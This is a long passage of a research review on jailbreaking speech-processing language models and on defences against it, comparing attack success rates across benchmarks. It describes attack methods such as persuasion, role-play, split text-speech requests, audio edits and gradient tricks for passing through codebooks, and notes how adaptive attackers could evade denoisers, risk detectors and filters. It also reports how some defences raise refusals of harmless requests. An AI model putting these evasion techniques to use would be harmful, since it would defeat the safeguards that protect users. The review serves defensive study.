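Peng and colleagues picked three of their twelve models to study the effect of architecture. They gave each model harmless, harmful and persuasion-based requests, as text and as speech, and recorded the hidden states in the last layer of the language model. They plotted these states with t-SNE, which reduces them to two dimensions and places similar states close together. The percentages are attack success rates for plain harmful requests.

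| Model | Input representation | Text | Speech | Pattern in the hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete tokens | 18.7% | 19.5% | Text and speech overlap |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous features | 6.9% | 7.3% | The kinds of spoken request stay separate |
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous features | 9.6% | 58.9% | All spoken requests fall into one cluster |

LLaMA-Omni's language model seems to barely distinguish harmful spoken requests from harmless ones, which would explain why it rarely refuses. GLM-4-Voice represents the spoken and written forms of a request similarly and refuses them about equally often. Peng and colleagues attribute this to its combination of discrete tokens and interleaved training, in which a model learns from sequences that switch between text and speech. They call token-based models of this kind the "most promising path" to robustness and say continuous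 encoders fail unless developers explicitly correct the mismatch between speech and text.

The case for GLM-4-Voice depends on which of the paper's two success rates for speech is right. The table that pairs text with speech gives 19.5%, while the tables on voices and languages give 26.4% for what should be the same recordings. The paper also uses 26.4% as the baseline for measuring how much audio attacks raise the success rate. Out of 246 requests, the two rates correspond to 48 and 65 harmful answers, compared with 46 for text. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the difference, because the models always chose their most probable next word.

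The higher figure, 26.4%, looks more typical of the model. Peng and colleagues also tested GLM-4-Voice with nine other sets of English recordings. Some varied the speaker's gender, accent or synthesizer, and others used human speakers. The success rates ranged from 24.8% to 32.5%, so 19.5% for the default voice would be an outlier. If 26.4% is correct, the success rate rises by 7.7 percentage points from text to speech instead of 0.8, which would be the third-largest increase among the twelve models, after LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0.

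### Tokens or training?

Even if 19.5% is correct, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discrete tokens. Qwen2-Audio uses continuous features and has a gap of only 0.4 points, and four of the other six continuous models in JALMBench also have small gaps.

The other two token-based models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, don't show a close match between text and speech, which Peng and colleagues attribute to poor speech processing. SpeechGPT answered 3.3% of spoken four-option multiple-choice questions correctly, and Spirit LM answered 9.7%. Guessing would give 25%, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. Spirit LM also had interleaved training, so combining interleaved training with discrete tokens doesn't guarantee that a model will treat text and speech alike.

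LLaMA-Omni and DiVA provide a more informative comparison. Both use Whisper large-v3 as their speech encoder and feed continuous features to an 8-billion-parameter language model from the Llama 3 family. LLaMA-Omni's gap is 49.3 points and DiVA's is 2.4. The two models connect the encoder to the language model differently, and DiVA learned to match speech to text through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Either difference could explain why the gaps differ, but the choice between discrete and continuous input can't, since both use continuous input.

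Interleaved training may well have helped GLM-4-Voice. To find out how much the tokens contributed, researchers would need two models that share the same underlying language model, training data and safety training, one with a quantizer and one without. JALMBench compares finished models that differ in all of these respects.

### Equal refusals do not mean robust refusals

A small gap between text and speech only means that a model refuses harmful requests about equally often in both. It may still refuse too rarely, and GLM-4-Voice refused less often than Qwen2-Audio in both. The gap also doesn't measure how well refusals withstand attacks. The next table compares the two models on all eight of JALMBench's attacks.

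| Spoken input | GLM-4-Voice | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 19.5% or 26.4% | 7.3% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Nested story | 26.0% | 28.9% |
| Role-play | 62.6% | 26.0% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 42.3% | 0.0% |
| Request split between text and speech | 2.0% | 72.0% |
| 18 simple audio edits | 61.0% | 34.1% |
| Best-of-N, 600 edited versions | 89.0% | 85.4% |
| AdvWave, black-box variant | 99.6% | 96.7% |

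GLM-4-Voice was more vulnerable to five of the eight attacks, equally vulnerable to one and less vulnerable to two. The role-play attack succeeded against it at nearly the same rate in text (61.0%) as in speech (62.6%). A close match between text and speech can therefore transfer jailbreaks as well as refusals, as the "alignment curse" predicts.

The audio edits changed properties such as speed, pitch and background noise, but not the words. If the codebook in GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer filtered out everything except the words, these edits should have made little difference. Instead, they raised the attack success rate against GLM-4-Voice by at least 34.6 points, compared with 26.8 for Qwen2-Audio. The edits may have altered the tokens, or the tokens may carry more than the words.

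Token-based models looked much safer against the attack that splits a request between text and speech. It succeeded on 0.8% to 5.7% of requests to the three token-based models and 21.1% to 81.3% of requests to the seven continuous ones. But a model has to combine the two parts before it can answer. All three token-based models gave fewer harmful answers to the split requests than to plain spoken ones, so they may have failed to combine the parts rather than refused, and success rates alone can't show which.

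The split-request attack accounts for most of the overall advantage of discrete tokens in JALMBench. Averaged over plain speech and all eight attacks, the success rate is 49.5% for the three token-based models and 57.0% for the seven continuous models. Without the split requests, the averages are 55.4% and 56.8%.

None of these eight attacks optimizes a waveform with gradients. Peng and colleagues ran the white-box version of AdvWave separately on three models, without requiring the added sound to pass for background noise. It succeeded on 72.4% of requests on SpeechGPT, 82.9% on Qwen2-Audio and 88.2% on LLaMA-Omni. SpeechGPT's rate might be lower because optimizing through a codebook is difficult, or equally because the model understands speech poorly. Even with discrete tokens, its rate was 51.7 points higher than with plain speech.

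### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Differences among continuous models also matter when someone fine-tunes them. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmless spoken questions and answers, then tested them on 520 harmful requests read aloud by a speech synthesizer. They used the HarmBench classifier to judge the responses. The speech encoders didn't change during training, so any loss of refusals had to come from changes in later parts of the model.

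In one experiment, Roh and colleagues selected the quarter of the training examples closest in meaning to harmful requests. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the recordings and another on their transcripts. The table gives the success rate of spoken harmful requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on text | After training on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 2.12% | 20.19% |
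| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 16.35% | 9.42% |

Training on text made Audio Flamingo 3 safer, and training on audio made it less safe. Both kinds of training made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe, text more than audio. Both models use continuous features from Whisper-family encoders. Roh and colleagues attribute the opposite patterns to the projector, which connects the encoder to the language model. They argue that Audio Flamingo 3's projector compresses speech into a region far from the text on which the model learned to refuse. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output on with little change, so speech stays closer to text.

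That explanation is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because it rests on only two models, which also differ in their training. The researchers support it by measuring a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's hidden states when it refuses and when it complies. In Audio Flamingo 3, the signal along this direction collapsed in the later layers after training on audio, whereas training on text preserved it. The evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni is much weaker. The original model complied with only one of the 520 requests, so the hidden states for compliance come from a single answer.

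Kimi-Audio, the only one of the three models with a quantization step, was not part of this comparison because its public training code requires audio. In the study's other experiments, quantization didn't protect it. The jailbreak success rate rose from 4.62% to 87.12% after training on the recordings closest in meaning to harmful requests, the largest increase in the study. But the rate varied greatly with the choice of data, reaching only 5.38% after training on a random quarter of the recordings and 32.69% after training on a random three quarters.

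The fine-tuned models evidently could still refuse. When Roh and colleagues added a written instruction to reject harmful requests, the success rate on the 520 requests fell to nearly zero in most cases, even for the versions that had been least safe. How well a model keeps refusing spoken requests therefore seems to depend on the language model's training and on how speech reaches it, and a codebook is only one part of that.

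### Quantization as a filter

If a codebook filters out perturbations, a coarser one should filter out larger perturbations because its cells are larger, but it also loses more of the speech.

*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) studies this trade-off in speech recognition. To remove perturbations, it places a neural audio codec in front of the recognizer, which compresses the sound into discrete tokens and then rebuilds a waveform from them. The study tests three codecs with two recognizers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, and varies the number of codebooks from 2 to 32. The codecs use residual quantization, so each extra codebook restores more detail.

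The attacker tried to cause as many transcription errors as possible. In the first test, the attacker optimized the perturbation against the recognizer without accounting for the codec, and could change each sample by at most 0.1% of the largest allowed value. The attack raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.3% to 38.5%, while random noise with the same limit had almost no effect. With a codec in place, the error rate under attack was 8.9% to 11.1%, compared with about 19% for conventional compression with MP3 or Opus.

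An intermediate quantization depth also seemed to work best in this test, giving the lowest error rate in several settings. With very few codebooks, the codec lost too much of the speech, and with many, it preserved too much of the perturbation.

The results changed once the attacker accounted for the codec. Prescott and colleagues' first adaptive attack used the straight-through estimator to get a gradient past the codebooks. With a limit five times as large as before, Whisper's error rate behind a codec was still only about 7%, compared with about 77% for unprotected Whisper in the non-adaptive test. But the attack's loss had hardly changed during optimization, so the low error rate was better evidence that the attack was weak than that the codec was strong.

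They then replaced the choice of the nearest codebook entry with a weighted mix of all entries. The replacement is used only to compute gradients, and the final test uses the real codec. The weight of entry j is

$$w_j(r)=\frac{\exp(-\lVert r-e_j\rVert^2/\tau)}{\sum_{\ell}\exp(-\lVert r-e_\ell\rVert^2/\tau)}$$

Here r is the vector to quantize, e_j is the j-th codebook entry, and τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. As τ approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest entry, as in the real quantizer. In the toy codebook with entries at 0 and 1, and with τ = 0.5, moving a feature from 0.30 to 0.40 raises the mix from 0.31 to 0.40, while the real quantizer returns 0 both times. The attacker can therefore use the gradient of the mix to move the feature towards the boundary.

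This attack caused many more errors when the codec used few codebooks or a middle number, and the apparent best depth largely disappeared. Adding codebooks usually reduced errors or made little difference, except when the DAC codec was paired with Whisper. An operator who chose a codec setting from the first test would be relying on an advantage that a better-informed attacker could remove. A stronger attack may be possible, since Prescott and colleagues didn't tune this one separately for each codec.

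The study tests speech recognition rather than jailbreaks, so its attacker only had to make the transcript wrong. A codec might block jailbreaks more effectively, because the perturbation must still produce a particular kind of answer after quantization. But AudioHijack has already steered GLM-4-Voice's output through its codebook, using a different approximation of the gradient, so quantization does not stop all targeted attacks.

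### When the tokens change

Zhang, Mi and colleagues optimized a perturbation that made 99.88% of S3Tokenizer's tokens wrong. Even random noise of equal energy changed 56.12% of them, so the tokenizer does poorly at the filtering it is supposed to do.

The attack aims only to make the recognizer mistranscribe speech. It gave a recognizer based on HuBERT a word error rate of 192.84%, which can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. Random noise of equal energy produced a rate of 9.83%, and the same perturbation shifted in time produced 13.92%. The damage therefore depends on how the perturbation lines up with the speech, and its energy alone explains very little.

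Models with continuous features were no safer from this attack than models with discrete tokens. On one set of English recordings, Qwen2-Audio's word error rate rose from about 3% to 97%. Zhang, Mi and colleagues targeted the features before quantization because both designs depend on them.

However, a high token error rate doesn't establish that a model will behave differently. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks that each changed nearly 100% of an image's tokens. One left 98% of a medical model's answers intact, while the other left 1% correct. The harmful attack had moved the underlying features about twice as far. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026), even unsuccessful attacks changed an average of 125 or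 126 of 128 tokens.

A new token may stand for a codebook entry very close to the old one, so the language model receives almost the same information. The 99.88% figure is meaningful because the transcripts also became badly wrong. By itself, the figure does not show whether a model would comply with a harmful request. Scrambled tokens would more often make the request unintelligible, whereas Ma and colleagues' jailbreak needed particular tokens.

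### A tokenizer trained to resist perturbations

Zhang, Mi and colleagues also built a tokenizer, ROSETok, meant to produce similar features for clean and disturbed speech. It has an encoder, nine codebooks in sequence and a decoder that rebuilds the sound. They trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, ROSETok learned to reconstruct clean recordings from about 96,700 hours of English and Chinese speech with random noise added. Its encoder also learned to match the features that Whisper computes from the clean speech, which preserves the meaning of the words as well as the sound. In a smaller version of the experiment, the score on noisy spoken commands was 60.0 with both the added noise and the Whisper features, 11.4 without the noise and 5.2 without the Whisper features. In the second stage, the researchers continued training on 2,000 recordings that they had perturbed with their own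 attack.

They tested the result by training a small language model to understand spoken commands from clean recordings, then scoring it on disturbed ones. Higher scores are better.

| Tokenizer | Clean speech | Random noise | Optimized perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken, features before quantization | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| StableToken, features after quantization | 91.0 | 89.5 | 27.9 |
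| ROSETok, first stage only | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, both stages | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken, an earlier tokenizer built to resist noise, lost almost nothing under random noise but nearly two thirds of its score under the optimized perturbation. Resistance to noise is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to an attacker. ROSETok did much better, with little loss on clean speech. The second stage also made speech rebuilt from attacked recordings easier to understand, raising its intelligibility score from 0.842 to 0.903 out of 1. On clean recordings, the score fell slightly, from 0.966 to 0.945.

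StableToken is the only tokenizer in this test with scores from both before and after quantization, so it allows a direct check of whether the codebook filters out the perturbation. The features after quantization scored lower on perturbed speech than those before it (27.9 against 35.0) and kept a smaller share of their clean score (31% against 36%). This result goes against the idea that quantization itself removes optimized perturbations, though one tokenizer and one task can't settle the question.

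ROSETok's scores come from features taken before quantization, so they measure the robustness of its encoder, not its discrete tokens. Its gains come from training that developers could also apply to a continuous encoder.

It is also unclear how well ROSETok would resist an attack designed specifically against it. Its second training stage used perturbations generated by the same method as those in the test, and the main experiments include no attack optimized against ROSETok. The codec results show that a defence's apparent strength can change a lot when the attacker adapts. Even if ROSETok resisted such attacks, it would pass a plainly spoken harmful request to the language model more faithfully, and refusal would still depend on that model.

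## Which controls cover which representation

Refusal training and a more robust tokenizer both change the model. An operator can also add controls around it: process the sound before the model receives it, adjust the model's activations, add a written instruction, or have separate software check the request or the answer. Some of these controls act on the speech representation, so they may work differently on a model with a codebook. Others handle only text and can run with any model design.

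A control that is compatible with a design may still fail to stop attacks on it. As the codec study showed, much depends on what the attacker knows, so it matters whether anyone has tested each control against an adaptive attack.

### Cleaning up the sound

An optimized perturbation depends on precise sample values, so small changes to the recording may break it. One defence adds random noise to every recording, and another runs a denoising algorithm. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) tested both on Qwen2-Audio, using perturbed recordings of 246 harmful questions in three synthetic voices.

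Denoising cut the attack success rate from 79.5% to 0.8%. It also raised the word error rate on clean read speech from 2.64% to 3.40% and lowered the average score for answers to harmless audio questions from 6.77 to 6.28 out of 10. Adding noise raised the word error rate more, to between 7.25% and 27.88% depending on the strength of the noise.

The attacker had optimized the perturbations on the undefended model, so the attack was not adaptive. An attacker who expected a denoiser could include it in the optimization. The researchers also judged safety by searching the answers for stock phrases, a method that can count a meaningless answer as safe.

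Codecs and ROSETok act early in the pipeline too, but their developers tested them on speech recognition and spoken commands, not on jailbreaks.

ALMGuard, by Jin and colleagues (2025), works much like a signal-level attack, but it promotes refusal. Feng and colleagues report that it perturbs selected bands of the mel-spectrogram to activate the model's existing safety behaviour, with little effect on the words.

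This method does depend on the representation. A continuous model receives the added signal as a shift in its feature vectors, but a codebook may round a small shift away. A developer searching for a suitable signal would also face the same vanishing gradient as an attacker.

Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, compared ALMGuard with their own defence on Qwen2-Audio. With ALMGuard, unsafe answers became more common on all three test sets, and the share of harmless requests the model refused rose by 12 percentage points. But the researchers were testing a competitor to their own defence, and they had retrained ALMGuard on their own data. The comparison also included no waveform optimized against the model and no adaptive attack, so it is weak evidence about how ALMGuard handles signal-level attacks.

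### Changing the model's activations

Djanibekov and colleagues also tried to repair the damage inside the model. They first measured how much each neuron reacts to a perturbation:

$$\Delta A_i=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\left|A_i(x_n+\delta_n)-A_i(x_n)\right|$$

Here A_i is the activation of neuron i, x_n is the clean input at position n, δ_n is the perturbation there, and L is the number of positions. They then took the neurons whose activations changed most on average and replaced those activations with the values from the clean recording, a method called activation patching.

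Patching blocked up to 99% of the attacks. Patching 5% of the language model's activations left the score on harmless questions almost unchanged (6.80, against 6.77 with no defence). However, the researchers tested the method against attacks using replacement activations from the clean recording, which an operator under attack doesn't have. For the harmless questions, they used activations from denoised audio instead. In practice, the protection would depend on how well the denoiser recovers the original speech.

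The method also triples the computation for each request. Djanibekov and colleagues argue that their attacker is already strong because it can compute gradients through the model. But the attacker optimized against the model without the patching, so the attack was not adaptive.

The formula compares the same position in two runs. This works for a continuous model because two recordings of equal length give the same number of vectors. SpeechGPT deletes repeated tokens, so a perturbed recording may give a longer or shorter sequence than the clean one, and the positions would no longer match. GLM-4-Voice avoids this problem because its token rate is fixed, but the study includes no token-based model.

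AEGIS needs no clean recording. Liao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Qwen2-Audio's hidden states and found that the middle and late layers still separated harmful inputs from harmless ones, even when a jailbreak had succeeded. But the probability of words that begin a refusal stayed near zero. They found a similar pattern in five other models and call it the "risk-to-refusal gap".

Their defence connects the two. A small network reads the hidden state at a middle layer and produces a risk score g between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, adapters in later layers change the hidden state h:

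$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,g\,B(A(h))$$

A and B are small trained matrices that push the model towards refusal, and α sets how strongly they push. The system raises α until the answer meets a predefined criterion for refusal.

Across six models and three test sets, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. When Liao and colleagues left the benchmark being tested out of training, the average was 2.6%, though Voxtral gave unsafe answers to 10.3% and 13.2% of recordings on two of the sets. Refusals of harmless requests rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points, which the researchers call marginal. On Voxtral, these refusals rose from 3.2% to 10.9%.

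Their comparison on Qwen2-Audio also covers other kinds of defence. One is the fine-tuning method from *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025), which aims to improve refusals of plain spoken questions. Its developers say jailbreaks may remain a risk. Another is SARSteer, which shifts the hidden states in a direction associated with refusal. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on each test set.

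| Defence on Qwen2-Audio | AJailBench | JALMBench subset | Spoken dialogues | Extra refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | – |
| ALMGuard | 13.1% | 22.7% | 43.6% | 12.0 points |
| Fine-tuning | 11.6% | 26.3% | 38.7% | 11.3 points |
| SARSteer | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | 41.6 points |
| Defensive system prompt | 9.7% | 27.0% | 33.9% | 12.0 points |
| Transcription by Whisper | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | 1.4 points |
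| AEGIS, tested benchmark left out of training | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 5.3 points |

AEGIS has a large lead, but the test for needless refusals was fairly easy. It used single harmless prompts in synthetic speech, whereas one of the harmful sets consisted of conversations between several speakers. A risk detector that flagged every conversation would do well on that set without losing points for blocking harmless conversations.

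Liao and colleagues judged the answers with LLaMA-Guard, a text classifier from Meta that misses many harmful answers in JALMBench, so the true rates may be higher throughout the table.

AEGIS acts after speech has entered the language model, so a developer could in principle train it for either representation. But none of the six models is among the token-based ones in JALMBench. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try an adaptive attack. An attacker who could compute gradients might add a loss term that keeps the risk score low.

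### Written instructions

A system prompt can tell any model to reject harmful requests, however the model takes in speech. Peng and colleagues tested three such prompts, adapted from defences for image-processing models, along with two filters on the models' answers. The table gives average attack success rates for the twelve models in JALMBench.

| Defence | Plain speech | Persuasion, 40 versions | AdvWave, black-box variant | Average |
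|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 90.4% | 96.2% | 53.7% |
| AdaShield prompt | 9.4% | 57.2% | 75.9% | 34.1% |
| FigStep prompt | 9.2% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 40.5% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 11.9% | 82.5% | 84.4% | 43.7% |
| LLaMA-Guard on the answer | 0.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 35.7% |
| Azure AI Content Safety on the answer | 12.6% | 84.2% | 80.6% | 43.1% |

The last column averages plain speech and all eight attacks. Over the eight attacks alone, the average rate is 57.8% with no defence, 37.2% with AdaShield and 40.1% with LLaMA-Guard. Some of the paper's column labels for the other six attacks seem to be switched. The paper lists an average of 88.9% for the request split between text and speech, but its results for individual models can't average more than about 66%. Switched labels would not change the overall averages.

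AdaShield gave the lowest average and was by far the best defence against persuasion, but it reduced accuracy on 455 spoken multiple-choice questions by up to 6.3 percentage points. The filters had little effect on accuracy, though answers to general-knowledge questions would rarely trigger a filter.

Averages over twelve models don't show whether discrete and continuous designs differ. The table also contains no signal-level attack, because the black-box variant of AdvWave only rewords the request. Roh and colleagues tested their written instruction only on plain speech.

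Peng and colleagues allowed some attacks many tries but did not tailor any to a particular defence. An attacker with white-box access who knew the system prompt could include that prompt when optimizing the attack.

### What a transcript leaves out

Because a transcript filter uses its own speech recognizer, it can protect a model of either design.

The transcript omits most of what distinguishes speech from writing. A panicked voice may produce the same transcript as a calm one, and a perturbed recording may produce the same transcript as the original, as Gupta and colleagues found with Whisper on SALMONN. The transcript also leaves out background sounds, and when two people talk at once, the recognizer may transcribe only one of them.

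A filter can stop an attack even if it can't detect the perturbation. In the AdvWave attacks and in Fang and colleagues' experiments, the recording contains the harmful request in plain words, which the filter can block. To get past the filter, the attacker would have to make the recognizer mistranscribe the request while the model still complied with it.

This protection fails when the recording doesn't contain the request. In Ma and colleagues' version with only optimized tokens, a speech recognizer would have had no harmful request to transcribe.

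Liao and colleagues tested transcription, though not as a filter, and its effect depended heavily on the attack. Having Whisper transcribe the audio cut unsafe answers from 42.5% to 3.2% on spoken dialogues but raised them from 16.7% to 31.1% on the JALMBench subset. That subset includes requests in other languages and requests with one word spelled out letter by letter, so the transcripts may have helped Qwen2-Audio understand requests it would otherwise have misheard. The study did not test an adaptive attack on Whisper.

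### Filtering the answer

An output filter is the control least tied to the input representation, because it receives only the model's answer. If two inputs lead to the same answer, the filter treats them the same way, whether the model took in vectors, speech tokens or text.

In JALMBench, the LLaMA-Guard filter cut the attack success rate on plain speech from 21.5% to 0.4%, so it caught about 98% of the harmful answers. On persuasive requests, it cut the rate only from 90.4% to 82.1%.

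Repeated tries explain part of the difference. If all 40 persuasive versions of a request drew harmful answers and the filter had an independent 2% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through about 55% of the time.

In the test, about 91% of the requests that worked without the filter still worked with it, so LLaMA-Guard must have missed a larger share of the answers to persuasive requests. A persuasive prompt may ask for an explanation or an example in a respectable context, and the answer may look respectable too.

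Other answers are harmful only in context. If someone asks whether a recording is suitable for a child, "yes" can be a dangerous answer, but a filter that checks only the answer can't detect the danger.

The filter's definition of harm may also differ from that of GPT-4o, the judge in JALMBench. Azure's filter caught only about 41% of the harmful answers to plain speech, so the choice of filter matters a lot.

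A filter that fails to stop an attack can still make it take more tries. Among requests that still succeeded, LLaMA-Guard increased the number of tries by an average of 118.6% across three attacks that use repeated attempts, and AdaShield increased it by 63.8%. With AdaShield, Best-of-N Jailbreaking needed an average of 105.5 tries instead of 57.7.

JALMBench doesn't test the filters on signal-level or token-level attacks. The filters might do better on these attacks than on persuasion, since optimized sound needn't change the words of the request, and the model's answers may resemble its answers to plain speech. Researchers who have kept the answers from such attacks could run LLaMA-Guard on them without repeating the optimization. This wouldn't test an adaptive attacker, who could also aim for answers that the filter lets through.

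### Guards that process the audio

A guard model can check the recording itself and block a request before the main model answers. It doesn't depend on how the main model represents speech, but it has its own speech representation, which an attacker can target.

SALMONN-Guard is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni fine-tuned to refuse harmful combinations of audio and text. In *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 10,000 examples and tested it on their own benchmark, SACRED-Bench. The benchmark's recordings need no optimization. Some overlap harmful speech with harmless speech, some put harmful background sounds behind harmless speech, and some contain a dialogue about a harmful topic, accompanied by a written question that looks innocent on its own.

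The next table compares the guard with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from Google. The last two rows use attacks from JALMBench.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SALMONN-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping speech | 37.25% | 12.93% |
| Harmful background sound | 88.56% | 5.16% |
| Dialogue with a written question | 63.93% | 14.08% |
| SACRED-Bench overall | 66.75% | 11.32% |
| Request split between text and speech | 13.41% | 0.00% |
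| Edited speech | 23.00% | 3.00% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives Gemini's overall rate as 65.41% and the guard's as about 20%. The table's figures of 66.75% and 11.32% look right, because they match the averages of the three category rates weighted by number of recordings, using Liao and colleagues' count of 1,364 dialogues.

By any of these figures, the mixed recordings succeeded against Gemini far more often than the two earlier methods did, but success meant two different things. For overlapping speech and background sounds, the researchers asked questions such as whether the recording was suitable for a five-year-old, and an attack succeeded if the model's answer raised no objection. This tests whether the model detects harmful sound, and a wrong answer needn't contain dangerous information. Only the dialogues test whether the model helps with a harmful request.

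Even there, speech is only part of the problem. In a separate test on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, harmful instructions succeeded 57.96% of the time as text alone and 65.03% as speech alone. Combining dialogue with a written question raised the success rate to 78.58%.

The guard's results on the two JALMBench attacks are encouraging because it was not trained on either. It also raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below about 1% for recordings of that kind. Harmless requests on sensitive subjects would be a harder test.

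The main experiments don't include optimized waveforms, token-level attacks or adaptive attacks. Fang and colleagues' signal-level attack succeeded on most recordings against Qwen2.5-Omni, the guard's base model. Fine-tuning may have made the guard more resistant, but the guard still takes continuous features as input, so an attacker can use gradients to optimize the audio against it.

OmniGuard also derives from Qwen2.5-Omni and covers text, images, video and audio. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained it to explain each verdict, which adds delay. The larger of its two versions correctly classified 89.2% of a set of synthesized spoken prompts, compared with 85.2% for GPT-4o.

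On MuTox, a collection of toxic and harmless speech, its accuracy was 75.4%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic clips found with the share of alarms that were correct, was only 43.7%. That F1 score implies about two and a half errors, either missed toxic clips or false alarms, for every toxic clip it correctly flagged.

*AudioGuard* (2026) points out that prompts read aloud by a synthesizer test little that a transcript filter could not handle. This limitation applies to OmniGuard's better result. The same paper warns that general audio models used as safety judges are expensive, sensitive to their instructions and often reliant on definitions of harm written for text. Zhu and colleagues' audio tests include no optimized waveforms, optimized token sequences or adaptive attacks on the guard.

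A guard that uses a codebook might be less exposed to gradient-based attacks, but Luo and colleagues caution that discrete tokens can lose acoustic cues relevant to safety. These cues probably include the background sounds in SACRED-Bench, especially if the tokenizer was trained mainly to preserve words.

### The price in refusals and delay

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues compared VoiceShield, a Whisper-based classifier that checks incoming audio, with a defensive system prompt. They tested both defences on ten open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

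| Measure | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, plain speech | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Attack success, harmful instruction stated openly | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Attack success, request framed as a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Attack success, request hidden among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Attack success, best of 20 voices and deliveries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
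| Attack success, best of 20 audio edits | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average of the six rows above | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the openly stated instructions but almost none of the attacks that searched over voices and deliveries. The prompt worked much better against those attacks, but it made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests.

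VoiceShield and the prompt cause similar increases in refusals of harmless requests relative to the protection they add, although Feng and colleagues describe VoiceShield as the more precise of the two. VoiceShield lowered average attack success by 8.0 percentage points and raised refusals of harmless requests by 13.6 points, or 1.7 points for each point of protection. The prompt lowered average attack success by 18.1 points and raised these refusals by 29.0, or 1.6 for each point of protection.

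Neither defence slowed the models much. VoiceShield's check takes 0.136 seconds, and blocking a request early saves the time the model would have spent answering. For requests that every model refused, the total time fell from 2.79 seconds to 1.96 with VoiceShield and to 2.38 with the prompt.

For requests that every model answered, the time rose from 6.35 to 6.57 seconds with VoiceShield. With the prompt, it fell to 4.45 seconds, but that figure is nearly meaningless because only two requests got an answer from every model. The times include the judge's evaluation, which a deployed system wouldn't need.

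The study doesn't cover commercial systems, adaptive white-box attacks or token-level attacks. Its attackers could try 20 versions of a request, but they didn't adapt their search to the defence.

### Coverage by type of attack

The last table compares these controls on plain speech and the two kinds of optimized attack. Arrows show the attack success rate, or the rate of unsafe answers, before and after the defence. "Untested" means the study named in the row reports no such test, and an asterisk marks the JALMBench subset that mixes plain requests with split ones.

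| Control and study | Tied to the model's speech representation? | Plain harmful speech | Signal-level attack | Token-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising (Djanibekov and colleagues) | No | Untested | 79.5% → 0.8% | Untested |
| ALMGuard (Liao and colleagues) | Yes | 16.7% → 22.7%* | Untested | Untested |
| Activation patching (Djanibekov and colleagues) | Partly: positions must match | Untested | 79.5% → about 1%, using clean recordings | Untested |
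| AEGIS (Liao and colleagues) | Partly: needs training for each model | 16.7% → 0.8%* | Untested | Untested |
| AdaShield prompt (Peng and colleagues) | No | 21.5% → 9.4% | Untested | Untested |
| Transcription by Whisper (Liao and colleagues) | No | 16.7% → 31.1%* | Untested | Untested |
| LLaMA-Guard on the answer (Peng and colleagues) | No | 21.5% → 0.4% | Untested | Untested |
| VoiceShield (Feng and colleagues) | No | 7.1% → 4.4% | Untested | Untested |
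| SALMONN-Guard (Yang and colleagues) | No | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| OmniGuard (Zhu and colleagues) | No | 89.2% of spoken prompts classified correctly | Untested | Untested |
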